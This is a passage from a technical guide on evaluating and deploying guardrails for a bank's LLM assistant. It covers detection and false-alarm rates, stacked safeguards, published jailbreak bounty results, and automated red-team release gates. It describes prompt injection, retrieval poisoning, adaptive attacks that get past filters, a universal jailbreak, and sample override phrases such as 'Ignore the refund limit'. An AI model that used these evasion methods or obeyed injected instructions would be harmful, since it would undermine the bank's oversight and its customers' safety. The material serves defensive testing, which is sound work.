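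Cost seems to be a smaller problem. AgentBouncer's judgements added $0.0036 to each coding task, or roughly $0.0005 per judgement. At that price, judging each of the bank's 1,000,000 daily requests once would cost about $460 a day. Longer policies, larger models or judging every step would raise the cost. AgentSentinel, an older system in the same comparison, made about 64 LLM calls per task and more than quadrupled both cost and time. A purely rule-based system added almost nothing to either.

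The usual way to reduce the delay is to run cheap checks first. If a classifier takes 40 ms and sends 3% of requests to a judge that takes 600 ms, the average delay is:

40 + 0.03 × 600 = 58 ms

The 3% still wait 640 ms. This arrangement can also miss attacks, depending on how the bank connects the checks. LiteLLM, a gateway for LLM traffic, can send a request that fails a simple check to a more advanced one instead of blocking it. The advanced check can then clear false alarms, but it never receives the attacks that the simple check missed. The bank therefore needs a low flagging threshold on the first check so that doubtful requests reach the judge.

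Checks can also run while the LLM is working. NeMo's speculative generation starts the reply and the input checks together, and discards the reply if a check fails. With the guardrail in the bank's example, it would discard about 1% of replies. Any tool call has to wait until the input check finishes. Masking has to finish before the LLM starts, because otherwise the LLM would receive the unmasked text.

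Many chat products stream their replies, showing the text as the LLM writes it. According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, NeMo by default shows the customer each piece of about 200 tokens before checking it. If a piece fails the check, the reply stops, but the customer has already received that piece, which is long enough to contain someone else's address and balance. Developers can have NeMo check each piece before showing it, which adds a pause before each one. The check also receives the last 50 tokens of the previous piece, so it can catch a harmful sentence that crosses the boundary. The bank should check first whenever a reply uses customer records. Even then, the customer may see the harmless beginning of an answer that turns harmful later.

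### The Agent Control Standard

Each agent framework connects guardrails in its own way, so a bank that changes frameworks may have to rewrite its checks. The Agent Control Standard is meant to solve this with a common interface. It launched on 27 May 2026, coordinated by staff of the security company Zenity, and on 2 September OWASP announced that the standard had been donated to its generative AI security project.

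The standard defines hooks, which are points where the agent's software pauses and describes its next step to a separate program called a Guardian Agent. There are hooks for user messages, tool calls, memory and other stages. When the standard launched, the Guardian Agent could allow, deny or modify the step. Fogel (2026), in *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, also lists asking and deferring. Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, helped found the standard and sells guardrails. Two other parts of the standard cover activity records in formats that security teams already use, and a live inventory of the agent's models and tools. A simple product can implement only a small mandatory core.

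With this interface, the bank could keep its refund rule when it changed frameworks. It would still have to write the rule and choose its classifiers, since the standard covers how checks connect, not how well they work. The Agent Control Standard (ACS) is also at an early stage, and a public copy of its roadmap leaves the deny and modify options for two widely used agent protocols, MCP and A2A, to a later version. If a supplier says its product "supports ACS", the bank should ask to see it deny a real tool call.

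The bank should also ask which ACS the supplier means, because Microsoft's Agent Control Specification has the same initials. Microsoft's version includes software that evaluates rules written in Cedar or Rego, another policy language, and denies the action if an error occurs. It is still in public preview, so its details may change.

The Banking Industry Architecture Network's draft *Agent Governance Protocol* requires three checks before an agent takes any consequential action. The agent must register what it intends to do, present a signed permission that the bank can revoke, and pass a policy check that may require human approval. For the bank's assistant, the signed permission could cover a single refund and expire when the conversation ends, so that text planted in the assistant's memory couldn't cause it to use that permission the next day.

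## Measuring how well guardrails work

Since many guardrails are classifiers, the bank can test them much as it tests the fraud model. Suppliers usually quote a detection rate from their own test data. The bank can't tell much from that rate about how many of its honest customers a guardrail would stop, or how long the guardrail would hold up against someone studying it.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

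Suppose the bank can run its input classifier at either of two thresholds. Setting A is the guardrail from the earlier example. Setting B has a higher threshold, so it flags fewer attacks and fewer legitimate inputs. The table shows one day of the bank's traffic, with illustrative rates.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Detection rate | 90% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
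| Attacks caught, out of 1,000 | 900 | 700 |
| Attacks missed | 100 | 300 |
| Harmless requests flagged, out of 999,000 | 9,990 | 999 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 41% |

Setting B misses three times as many attacks as setting A, but its alerts are far more likely to be correct. Each day, B lets through 200 more attacks and blocks 8,991 fewer harmless requests, or about 45 fewer for each extra attack missed. Which setting is better depends on how much a missed attack and a blocked customer each cost the bank.

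Odds make it easier to see where the difference in precision comes from. The bank receives one attack for every 999 harmless requests, so:

odds that a flagged request is an attack = (1 / 999) × (detection rate / false positive rate)

The last ratio is 90 for setting A and 700 for setting B. It would have to be 999 for half the alerts to be real. Raising setting A's detection rate to 100% would increase its precision only to 9.1%, whereas halving its false positive rate would increase precision to 15.3%.

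A test needs a lot of harmless text to measure such low rates. If a guardrail flags ten out of 10,000 harmless requests, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.05% to 0.18%, or about 480 to 1,840 false alarms a day at the bank. With 100 flagged out of 100,000, the range narrows to 0.08% to 0.12%. If the bank takes the requests from live traffic, some of them will be attacks, so people have to read the flagged ones to see which are harmless. In 10,000 live requests, setting B would flag about ten harmless requests and seven attacks. Counting all 17 as false alarms would overstate the rate by 70%.

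### Testing on unfamiliar data

Developers often test a classifier on some of their data that they kept out of training. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, shows how misleading this can be for guardrails. The study combined 18 public datasets containing 105,000 texts in total, 47% of them malicious. Some of the datasets contain only attacks and others only harmless text, such as Enron's company emails. A classifier can therefore score well by recognising which dataset a text came from, without learning much about attacks. A separate classifier that Fomin trained to identify the dataset was right 96.6% of the time.

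To remove this shortcut, Fomin trained classifiers on all but one dataset, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The classifiers were linear probes, simple models that classify a text from the numbers an LLM computes while processing it. Fomin measured their performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text. For probes on one LLM, AUC fell from 0.996 in the usual test to 0.912 on the left-out datasets. Across four LLMs, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

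Some of the results behind these averages were much worse. The probe flagged 0.8% of the Enron emails in the usual test, but 17.4% when it had never trained on Enron. A bank whose assistant reads merchants' emails could likewise find in the first week that its probe flags far more of them than testing suggested. Fomin also tried seven standard remedies for this kind of problem, and the best improved accuracy by 0.7 percentage points.

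Of two products made specifically to detect prompt injection, one missed most indirect injections and the other flagged most harmless text. ProtectAI's detector caught only 8% of indirect injections and flagged 4.2% of harmless text. Deepset's detector caught 99.8% of attacks according to Fomin's headline figure, although a breakdown gives 96.6% for jailbreaks. It also flagged 82.4% of harmless text, a rate that would mean flagging about 823,000 of the bank's harmless requests every day.

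A guardrail can also work well against one threat but poorly against the one the bank needs to stop. LlamaGuard, Meta's moderation model, caught 97.4% of openly harmful requests but only 27.4% of indirect injections. Fomin's own probe caught 66.7% of the injections, but it wrongly flagged 6.8% of harmless text, compared with 3.0% for LlamaGuard. The probe also needs access to an LLM's internals, so a bank that rents its model would have to run a second, open model for the probe.

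Fomin then used a small LLM as a judge and changed only its instructions:

| Instructions to the judge | Indirect injections caught | Harmless text flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain request to classify the text | 11% | 1.4% |
| Mentions indirect injection by name | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Includes three worked examples | 46% | 3.5% |
| Tells the judge it is a security analyst | 93% | 18.9% |

The security-analyst version detects many attacks but also raises many false alarms, as the last column shows, and it flagged 91.1% of one set of harmless emails. A larger, newer judge would probably do better. Even so, the bank should treat the judge's prompt as part of the guardrail and repeat the tests whenever someone edits it. Each of these prompts also gives a fixed balance between detection and false alarms, whereas the bank can adjust that balance in a classifier by changing its threshold.

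### Detection at a fixed false positive rate

If two guardrails run at their suppliers' default thresholds, the one with the higher detection rate may just be flagging more prompts overall, including harmless ones. A fairer comparison sets both to the same false positive rate. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, compared a range of detectors this way, training them on 694 prompts and testing them on three collections not used in training.

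One of the detectors was RoBERTa, a small language model trained as a classifier. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught 96% of attacks in data like its training data, but only 58% in an unfamiliar mix of harmful requests and ordinary instructions. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 44% of the unfamiliar attacks. The familiar test set is too small to measure a 1% rate, because it had 40 harmless prompts and one false alarm is 2.5% of them.

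The second collection includes harmless prompts that contain suspicious words, such as "ignore" or "system". A simple model based on word frequencies caught 54% of attacks in this collection at a 5% false positive rate. After the researchers added flags for typical attack phrases, detection fell to 5%, presumably because the harmless prompts also triggered the flags. Bank customers also write things like "ignore my last message", so a rule that looks helpful in a demonstration could reduce detection in the same way.

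ProtectAI's classifier, apparently the one Fomin tested, caught none of the attacks in this collection at a 1% false positive rate. On the third collection, a more conventional set of injections, it was the best of the detectors compared at both 1% and 5% false positive rates. A buyer who looked at only one of these benchmarks could therefore have ranked it very differently depending on which one they chose.

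Even these results may be optimistic, because the researchers worked out each low-rate threshold from the test collection itself, whereas the bank has to choose its threshold before the attacks arrive. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, measured how much that matters for filters against retrieval poisoning, in which someone plants documents so that an assistant gives a wrong answer to a chosen question. Unlike training-data poisoning, this doesn't change the model itself.

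Kumar and Sahaym's own filter caught every planted document in a medical collection, where the planted documents were much shorter than the real ones. After they matched the lengths, the filter missed 98.6% of the planted documents at the threshold it would have used in practice, and 32% when the threshold was reset to give a 5% false positive rate. Its AUC was still 0.953, so a supplier who reported only AUC could have sold the filter without disclosing that it missed nearly all the planted documents at its normal threshold.

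These tests contain another accidental clue besides length. The published code for PoisonedRAG, a widely used attack, puts the target question at the start of each planted document. Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from these documents and changed nothing else. The search still returned 93% of them, but a published filter called RAGuard missed 76% instead of 19%, with a false positive rate of about 6% both times. They also tried a crude check that looks for the question word for word, which missed none before the deletion and 88% after.

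At least eight of the 21 published evaluations they reviewed used planted documents that contained the test question, and 12 gave no false positive rate for the threshold in use. Their own experiments were small, with 40 test questions per condition. The bank should hide its test instructions in files that look like real merchants' files, because a real attacker has no reason to include the test question.

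### Attackers who adapt

All of these tests use attacks prepared in advance, but a determined attacker changes the attack after each failure, as Dingeto and Leeney's attacking LLM did. In published tests, an adaptive attacker got 97.7% of planted documents past Kumar and Sahaym's filter. A second type of attack beat the strongest safeguard in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) 19% of the time, up from 3%.

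A detection rate measured on fixed attacks is therefore closer to a best case than a forecast. The bank should have its red team run adaptive attacks on each candidate guardrail and report the results along with the effort they took. "The testers reached 12 of 60 attack goals in 80 hours" (an illustrative result) is more useful than "the guardrail blocks 95% of attacks". An attempt should count as a success only if it gets past the guardrail and also gets the assistant to do the harmful thing.

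Attackers may also want a guardrail to block harmless content. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* that imperceptible changes to ordinary pictures could make image guardrails reject them. The attack worked 78% to 84% of the time across four guardrails, whatever text the user entered with the picture. The attackers had full access to each guardrail model, so the finding applies most directly to models that anyone can download.

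If the bank let customers upload photographs of receipts, someone could use such images to get honest customers refused. The bank should therefore measure false positives under attack as well as in normal traffic. It should also avoid severe automatic responses, such as locking an account because of one flagged picture.

### What a second guardrail adds

Suppose two guardrails each miss 10% of attacks, and the bank blocks a request if either one flags it. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the second adds nothing and the pair still misses 10%. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the formula for the cases in between:

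joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 when they are independent. If both miss rates are 10% and the correlation is 0.5, the pair misses 1% + 0.5 × 9% = 5.5%.

A second guardrail increases false positives, however, because either guardrail can raise one. If each independently flags 1% of harmless requests, together they flag 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%, or nearly 20,000 of the bank's harmless requests a day instead of 9,990 with one.

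In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested whether real guardrails make independent mistakes. The study used 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which a guardrail should stop. A set of 174 pattern rules missed 13.4% of these dangerous actions and an LLM judge missed 10.5%. Only 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their mistakes were independent. When Yang paired two judges that each missed 10.5%, 5.2% got past both, compared with an expected 1.1%. Some dangerous actions are probably hard for any judge to recognise, but Yang could not establish how much of the overlap this explains.

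If their errors were independent, two guardrails at setting B would together catch 91% of attacks and raise about 2,000 false alarms a day. That would be better than a single guardrail at setting A, which catches 90% and raises 9,990. But the median correlation between Yang's pairs of judges was 0.43, when a decision to send an action for human review counted as a miss. With that correlation, the two guardrails at setting B would catch only 82%. If the bank only tests each guardrail separately, it can't tell which result it would get.

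Yang also found that a guardrail's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to how much it adds to other guardrails. An extra pack of rules reduced the rule set's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions by itself but caught a few that three judges had missed.

Some of the results depended on how Yang counted human review. One judge sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person, and treating those as misses instead of catches reversed five conclusions. The bank should count a referral as a catch only if someone will look at it before the transfer goes through. On an unfamiliar set of actions, the rules missed 52.9%. The test also had no adaptive attacker, and an attacker who knows the rules could presumably get even more past them.

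Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a larger stack, with seven safeguards around two older open models. Their main attack succeeded 74% of the time against the undefended model. One safeguard, a classifier that reads prompts and replies, cut this to 3%. Another cut it to 65%, and the other five made no measurable difference. The full stack refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% predicted from measuring each safeguard separately. A safeguard can refuse harmless requests even if it stops no additional attacks. Ordinary customers should see fewer refusals than in these tests, which included harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

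A stack can do worse than the arithmetic predicts when its parts interfere with each other. *DefenseComposer* (2026) identifies three causes of interference in a small set of agent tasks: one defence removes information that another needs, the defences run in the wrong order, or one blocks more than it has to. The bank could easily make the first mistake by masking account numbers before the refund rule compares them.

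### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of stacked guardrails. Its Constitutional Classifiers block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how staff write rules for permitted and forbidden content, and how an LLM generates training examples from those rules. One classifier checks the user's request, and a second checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

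On a sample of prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming exercise, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with ordinary safety training. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%, so the output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the attacks the input classifier missed. The initial 14% rate was low partly because many testers had reworded their questions so heavily that even a model with no safety training gave a harmful answer only 16% of the time.

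That version also refused about 44% of Anthropic's normal traffic, which made it unusable as a product. An improved version with the same rules did even better on these prompts and refused about 1.74% of traffic, but the testers had aimed their attacks at the earlier version. Another version, which covered only chemical weapons, added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and cut successful jailbreaks from 86% to under 5% in a separate automated test. The 0.5% success rate and the 0.38-point increase in refusals therefore come from different versions and do not describe a single system.

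The red-teaming exercise offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours on it, and Sharma and colleagues report that none succeeded. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* later reported that a bug bounty on the first generation had found a universal jailbreak. Testers also found a software fault that let through up to 128 tokens of a reply after the output classifier had flagged it, which a test of the classifier alone would have recorded as a successful block.

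Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The old output classifier checked replies without the user's request, so attackers could get the model to disguise a harmful reply as a harmless one. The new classifiers check the reply and the request together. A linear probe that takes little compute checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier, and the system combines both scores. The researchers found that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier are more independent of each other than the errors of two separate classifiers, which fits Yang's finding that different kinds of guardrail work best together.

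In a month-long trial on live traffic, the final system flagged 0.05% of requests. At that rate, the bank would see about 500 flagged requests a day. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, red teamers found one serious vulnerability, a method that got the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in substantial detail. They found no universal jailbreak.

This works out at 0.005 serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the older design. The improvement may well be real, but one discovery is very little evidence, and the new rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.028, which is above the old figure. The bounty for an intermediate version is another reason for caution, because its participants found no universal jailbreak but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

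These results concern weapons information, and the bank can't assume they carry over to hidden refund instructions. It can test the way Anthropic did, by paying people to try to beat the complete system and checking how much ordinary traffic the same version refuses.

### A test protocol for choosing a guardrail

The numbers below are illustrative.

1. **State the job.** The bank writes down where the guardrail will sit, which attacks it must catch and what happens to flagged text. A guardrail for merchants' files needs different tests from one that stops customers asking for money-laundering advice.

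2. **Collect harmless text from the bank itself.** The team runs the guardrail in shadow mode on 100,000 requests, and people read everything it flags. A separate set holds awkward but honest cases, such as a customer who pastes in a phishing email and asks whether it is genuine. The team reports the two sets separately, because the awkward cases are much rarer in real traffic.

3. **Collect attacks from several sources.** At least one source should be new to the supplier, and the bank's own red team is the obvious choice. The team also checks whether a trivial rule, such as document length, can separate the attacks from the harmless text. If it can, a high score on that test proves very little.

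4. **Choose the threshold, then leave it alone.** The team sets each candidate to a 0.1% false positive rate on one week of harmless traffic and tests it on another week. It then repeats the comparison at 1%.

5. **Report each type of attack separately, with the number tested.** The classifier that Ahmed and colleagues built caught 95.9% of harmful prompts overall, a figure that conceals its trouble with attacks wrapped in harmless templates. Small samples also leave a lot of doubt. If a guardrail catches 180 of 200 attacks, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 93%.

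6. **Let the red team adapt.** Testers get the guardrail's documentation and the same number of hours for each candidate. They try to get attacks through, and they also try to make it block honest customers.

7. **Test the complete stack.** The team switches on every control, repeats the tests and records what each layer catches that the others miss. It also counts the false alarms from the whole stack. A layer that adds only false alarms should go.

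8. **Record the exact configuration.** This includes the model version, the threshold and any judge's prompt. For one of Yang's judges, the supplier used a different model version from the one requested in 50 of 112 batches, so the bank should log the version that actually answered each call.

The seventh step can change which guardrail the bank should buy. Suppose the bank's existing controls miss 60 of 1,000 test attacks, and two new guardrails raise the same number of false alarms. The first catches 92% of all the attacks but only six of the 60 that the existing controls miss. The second catches 60% of all the attacks and 40 of those 60. The bank should buy the second, even though the first catches more attacks when each guardrail is tested on its own.

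## Putting the tests into the build and release pipeline

A test result applies only to the version that the team tested. A week after the bank compares guardrails and chooses one, a developer may rewrite a sentence in the assistant's prompt, or the supplier may replace the model. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) argues that most changes to an agent's behaviour start outside the team that owns it, for example when a provider retires a model version or another department revises a policy. The bank therefore needs tests that start automatically when something changes, and others that run even when nothing seems to have changed.

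### Four tiers of tests

The table shows an example schedule for the assistant and the fraud model. The assumptions are that the software runs ten test conversations at a time, that each conversation takes ten seconds and costs three cents, and that testers cost $100 an hour.

| Trigger | What runs | Duration | Cost | If it fails |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| A developer changes a prompt, model, tool or guardrail | 40 stored attacks and 40 harmless requests, three times each; forged tool calls | 5 minutes | $7 | The pipeline blocks the change |
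| Every night | 2,000 attack attempts, 2,000 harmless requests, 1,000 scanner prompts | 1.5 hours | $150 | An engineer investigates, and releases wait |
| Monthly release, or a new tool or data source | Everything above, 80 hours of red teaming, and all the fraud model tests | 1 week | $8,500 | Developers fix the fault and repeat the tests |
| The supplier changes its model | The nightly tests at once, then the automated release tests | 1 day | $300 | The bank keeps the old version, or switches off the refund and email tools |

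The first tier has to be quick because a developer is waiting for it. It is mainly regression tests, which check that old faults have not come back. Song recommends only ever adding cases to a regression set. As the bank's set grows, the team can move older attacks to the nightly run instead of deleting them.

The fraud model always gives the same payment the same score, so repeating its tests each night would add nothing. The bank reruns the evasion test whenever it retrains the model or changes the threshold. Poisoning, extraction and membership inference tests take longer and can run in the release tier.

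Published figures suggest that this schedule is realistic. TrustyAI, an open-source project whose tools Red Hat includes in its platform, says a quick garak scan with three probes takes about five minutes and one based on OWASP's top ten takes about two hours. Arize, which sells monitoring software, says a sweep of 42 requests, including the judge's calls, costs a few cents.

Costs for agents are harder to predict. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports 7,605 trials that cost $227 in total, or about three cents each, but estimates that a complex agent on a leading model costs $5 to $15 per run. At those prices, the bank's 5,000 nightly runs would cost between $25,000 and $75,000. The bank should measure the cost of running its own assistant before setting a schedule.

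A supplier may change its model without telling anyone. Bhardwaj imagines a support agent that routes 93% of tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after a silent update that the team discovers only through complaints. The bank can reduce this risk by requesting a fixed model version and comparing it with the version logged for each answer. If the supplier doesn't report versions reliably, a sudden change in the nightly results may be the first sign of an update.

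### What to version

When a nightly result gets worse, the team has to work out what changed. Song recommends a release manifest, a single record of prompts, tools, knowledge and policy, so that the team can restore them all together. Restoring only the old model could pair it with a prompt written for the new one.

| Item | What the bank records |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, temperature and other settings |
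| Prompts | System prompt and tool descriptions |
| Tools | Code, permissions and limits |
| Documents | A snapshot of the search index |
| Guardrails | Models, thresholds, rules and their order |
| Test sets | Every attack and harmless request, and the scanner's version |
| Judge | Model, instructions and rules for success |
| Fraud model | Training data, threshold and the list of changes a thief can make |
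| Gates | The result required to pass each test |

The judge causes the most confusion. If the measured attack success rate rises from 2% to 4% in the week that the bank updates its judge, the assistant may be no worse than before. To check, the team should save its transcripts and run the new judge on last week's before changing anything else.

Gates can also change without anyone editing the application. Red Hat (2026) describes a pipeline file that refers to a named collection of tests, so a new threshold in the collection applies automatically to every pipeline that uses it. This is convenient for a central security team, but two releases that both passed may have met different standards.

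### Gates for systems that answer differently each time

The assistant may refuse an attack four times and carry it out on the fifth. Song addresses this with pass^k, a measure under which a scenario passes only if all k trials pass, with k between three and five. This works well for attacks that usually succeed. But an attack that succeeds 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing all five trials, and one that succeeds 2% of the time has a 90% chance. The bank can use pass^k for the quick tests on each change, but it needs many more attempts to find rarer failures.

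Suppose the release team makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. The highest success rate p that is still consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, comes from:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1.0%

The true success rate is therefore below about 1%, so up to ten of the bank's 1,000 daily attacks could succeed if they resembled the ones in the test. If the test had included only 100 attacks and all had failed, the upper limit would be about 3%.

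If one attempt in 300 succeeds, the limit rises to about 1.6%. But if that attempt sent a refund to the wrong account, the bank should stop the release regardless of that limit, because the developers now have a working attack to fix.

Less severe failures, such as leaks of the system prompt, may already happen at a low rate that the bank accepts, so the gate has to detect an increase. If the bank already knows the old rate well from months of nightly runs, it needs about 190 attempts for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 5%. If it has to measure both versions, it needs about 460 attempts on each, because both results contain chance variation. Both figures allow a 5% chance of a false alarm and test only for an increase.

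The bank could make 200 attempts and fail the version if eight or more succeed. A version with an attack success rate still at 2% would fail this gate about 5% of the time, and one at 5% would fail about 79% of the time.

Bhardwaj proposes a third verdict, "inconclusive", for results that can't separate a real change from chance, and uses a sequential test to avoid unnecessary attempts. At the bank, the software would keep a running ratio of how well the results fit a 5% attack success rate compared with a 2% rate. Each successful attack multiplies the ratio by 0.05 / 0.02 = 2.5, and each failed one by 0.95 / 0.98 = 0.97. The version fails if the ratio reaches 16 and passes if it falls to 0.21, limits that follow from the chosen error rates. For example, a version passes if it resists the first 51 attacks and fails if four of the first 32 succeed.

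This method cut the number of trials by 78% in Bhardwaj's experiments. The software has to run the attacks in random order, or the first few types on the list will decide the result. An early pass is weaker evidence than 300 clean attempts, because it only favours 2% over 5%. If the ratio hasn't reached either limit when the budget runs out, the result is inconclusive. For safety rules, Song counts a verdict the grader could not settle as a failure, and the bank could treat an inconclusive result the same way.

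### Too many gates, and averages that hide failures

Each extra gate is another chance of a false alarm. If the bank has 50 independent gates with a 5% false alarm rate each, a sound release will fail at least one of them 92% of the time:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%

Developers who see this every month will soon stop trusting the gates. One remedy is to lower each gate's false alarm rate to 0.1%, which brings the total back to about 5% but raises the number of attempts per gate from 190 to about 420. Another is to rerun a failed gate once with fresh attempts and block the release only if it fails again. Rerunning a gate until it passes would make it useless. With one rerun, sound releases would fail about 12% of the time, but the chance of catching a rise from 2% to 5% would drop from 80% to 64%.

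The bank could instead let only a few tests block a release, those for its worst outcomes, such as wrongful refunds and leaked customer files, and simply report the other results. It should not combine all the results into one score. In Song's example, a combined score would approve a release that raises accuracy from 86% to 91% but breaks a compliance rule 4% more often.

EvalHub, the open-source service that Red Hat uses to run evaluations, can have this problem. According to Red Hat's *Evaluate LLMs with EvalHub*, teams can set thresholds for individual tests, but the overall result compares a weighted average with a single threshold. If ten tests have equal weight, and nine score 100% while the refund test scores 80%, the average is 98%, so the bank would have to check the refund result separately.

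### Reworded attacks and worn-out test sets

The calculations above assume independent attempts. Suppose the 300 attempts are really ten attacks with 30 rewordings of each. If the assistant resists one version of an attack because it recognises the trick, it will probably resist most of the others. A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much information is left:

effective attempts = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

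Here n is the number of attempts, m is the number of versions of each attack and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 300 attempts, 30 versions of each attack and a correlation of 0.5, the test is equivalent to about 19 independent attempts. If none succeeds, the true rate could be as high as about 14%, compared with 1% from the simple calculation. Repeating one prompt has the same weakness, because it measures how much the assistant's answers vary and reveals little about other attacks.

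The bank should therefore count distinct attacks as well as attempts. Even with 300 distinct attacks, the results apply only to the kinds of attack the team sampled.

A fixed set of attacks also becomes less informative as developers work with it. They read the failures, adjust the prompt or add a rule, and rerun the set until the assistant passes. After a few months, a 0% attack success rate may show only that the assistant resists those particular attacks. The set is still useful for regression testing, but it no longer estimates how well the assistant would resist a new attacker.

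The red team can get that estimate by keeping a second set of attacks that developers never read and using it only before releases. If the assistant's attack success rate is 0.5% on the open set and 6% on the hidden one, the developers have probably tuned the assistant to the open set. Once the red team explains a hidden failure to the developers, it moves that attack to the open set and writes a replacement. Even a pass or fail result reveals something about the hidden attacks, so developers shouldn't be able to run the hidden set whenever they like.

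### A harmless request for every attack

A guardrail that blocks every prompt gets a perfect score on a test made only of attacks, as Red Hat (2026) points out. The bank therefore pairs each stored attack with a harmless request that resembles it. "Ignore the refund limit" is paired with "please ignore my last message", and the malicious PDF with a harmless one that asks customers to email their receipts to the shop. A change has to pass the tests for both the attacks and the harmless requests.

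Red Hat (2026) found weaknesses in a guardrail made of 35 pattern rules using a set of this kind with only 13 prompts. The rules blocked three obvious attacks but missed four subtler ones. They also blocked four harmless questions, including one about turning off a webcam filter. ProtectAI's classifier got 12 of the 13 right. The set takes little more than a second to run, at roughly 90 milliseconds a prompt, so it would easily fit into the bank's first tier.

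Red Hat then ran both guardrails through EvalHub on a larger collection of public prompts, about half of them harmless:

| | Pattern rules | ProtectAI's classifier |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attacks blocked | 16.5% | 82.3% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| Median delay | 14 ms | 45 ms |
| Time to run the test on a laptop | about 1 minute | just under 3 minutes |

The classifier is clearly better, but basing a gate on this test alone would be a mistake. With a 2.3% false positive rate, the classifier would block almost 23,000 of the bank's harmless requests a day. ProtectAI's detector also did badly on indirect injections in Fomin's tests, so a good score on typed prompts is no evidence that it would stop the merchant's PDF.

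### Red Hat's pipeline from start to finish

Red Hat's OpenShift AI platform joins testing and protection in one documented system. Red Hat describes the parts: garak attacks the model, NeMo Guardrails protects it, and EvalHub starts the tests and collects the results. Red Hat's *Test model safety with automated risk assessment* gives the steps:

1. The team supplies the address of the target, which can be a model alone or a model behind guardrails. Running both shows what the guardrails add.
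2. An LLM writes test prompts for eight categories of harm, including fraud and malware, and varies details such as the user's region and writing style. Teams can describe further categories in ordinary English.
3. The software sends each prompt unchanged. A judge LLM sorts the replies into "complied", "rejected", "alternative" and "other", and a verdict counts only if the judge's confidence is at least 70%.
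4. Prompts that the target refused go through a series of stronger attacks. The software replaces the system prompt with hostile instructions, alters the wording, and translates the request into Chinese. Finally, an attacking LLM rewrites the request in response to the target's answers. A prompt drops out of the series as soon as one attack works.
5. The report gives the attack success rate as the share of original prompts that got through by any method.

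The release gate comes from Red Hat's guide to EvalHub's command-line tool. In its GitHub example, a proposed change to the model, the prompts or the test configuration starts an evaluation, and the pipeline waits up to an hour for the result. If the evaluation fails, the command returns an error code and GitHub blocks the change.

The bank would have to adapt this example. Its list of triggers leaves out guardrail settings and tools, so a developer could raise the refund limit without starting a test. The step that saves the results takes the first completed job listed from the past hour, which could belong to another change. The bank should save the job's ID and use it to find the right results.

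More seriously, the risk assessment counts a prompt as rejected if the target returns a web error. If the assistant crashed at the start of a run, it could get a perfect safety score. The harmless requests in the other half of the test would expose this, since a crashed assistant can't answer them either. The bank should also fail any run with more than a few errors.

Some of the attacks need access that the bank's attackers wouldn't have. A customer in the chat window can't replace the system prompt, so an attack that succeeds that way may not matter for the assistant. The judge also reads only replies, so the bank would still have to check the payment log for refunds. Red Hat's sample categories for an invented bank include customers who want to report suspicious activity, and most banks would want their assistant to help with that.

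Garak's evaluation threshold also needs care, because sources define it differently. Red Hat describes it as the score above which a single reply counts as harmful, with a default of 0.5. The course *Automated AI Red Teaming at Scale* describes it as the share of attempts that must succeed before a probe fails. If the bank followed the course and set the threshold to 0.01, expecting a gate at a 1% attack success rate, it could end up counting almost any doubtful reply as a successful attack.

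NVIDIA's *LLM Vulnerability Scanning* reports results for a similar combination of garak and NeMo Guardrails. NVIDIA scanned a sample chatbot running on Llama 3.3 70B, adding protection in layers. With every layer on, the chatbot resisted all the attacks in 14 of garak's 16 categories, but only 11% and 47% of them in the other two.

The intermediate results are a good reason to test every prompt change. Adding general instructions to the prompt, with no other protection, made the chatbot weaker in 12 of the 16 categories. In one category of prompt injection, the share of attacks it resisted fell from 100% to 10%. NVIDIA comments that such instructions can improve protection, but most of these figures don't fit that, so the transcripts are worth checking. NVIDIA also didn't test harmless requests, and some of the perfect scores may come from a chatbot that refuses too much.

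Parts of Red Hat's system are unfinished. EvalHub is generally available, according to SecurityBrief, but Red Hat labels the automated risk assessment a Technology Preview and advises against using it in production. Red Hat's *Technology Preview features* also lists setting pass thresholds in the dashboard and applying NeMo Guardrails to agents' tool calls through a gateway. The bank could use these preview features for extra information, but shouldn't yet let a release depend on them.

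### Other pipelines, and the missing fraud model

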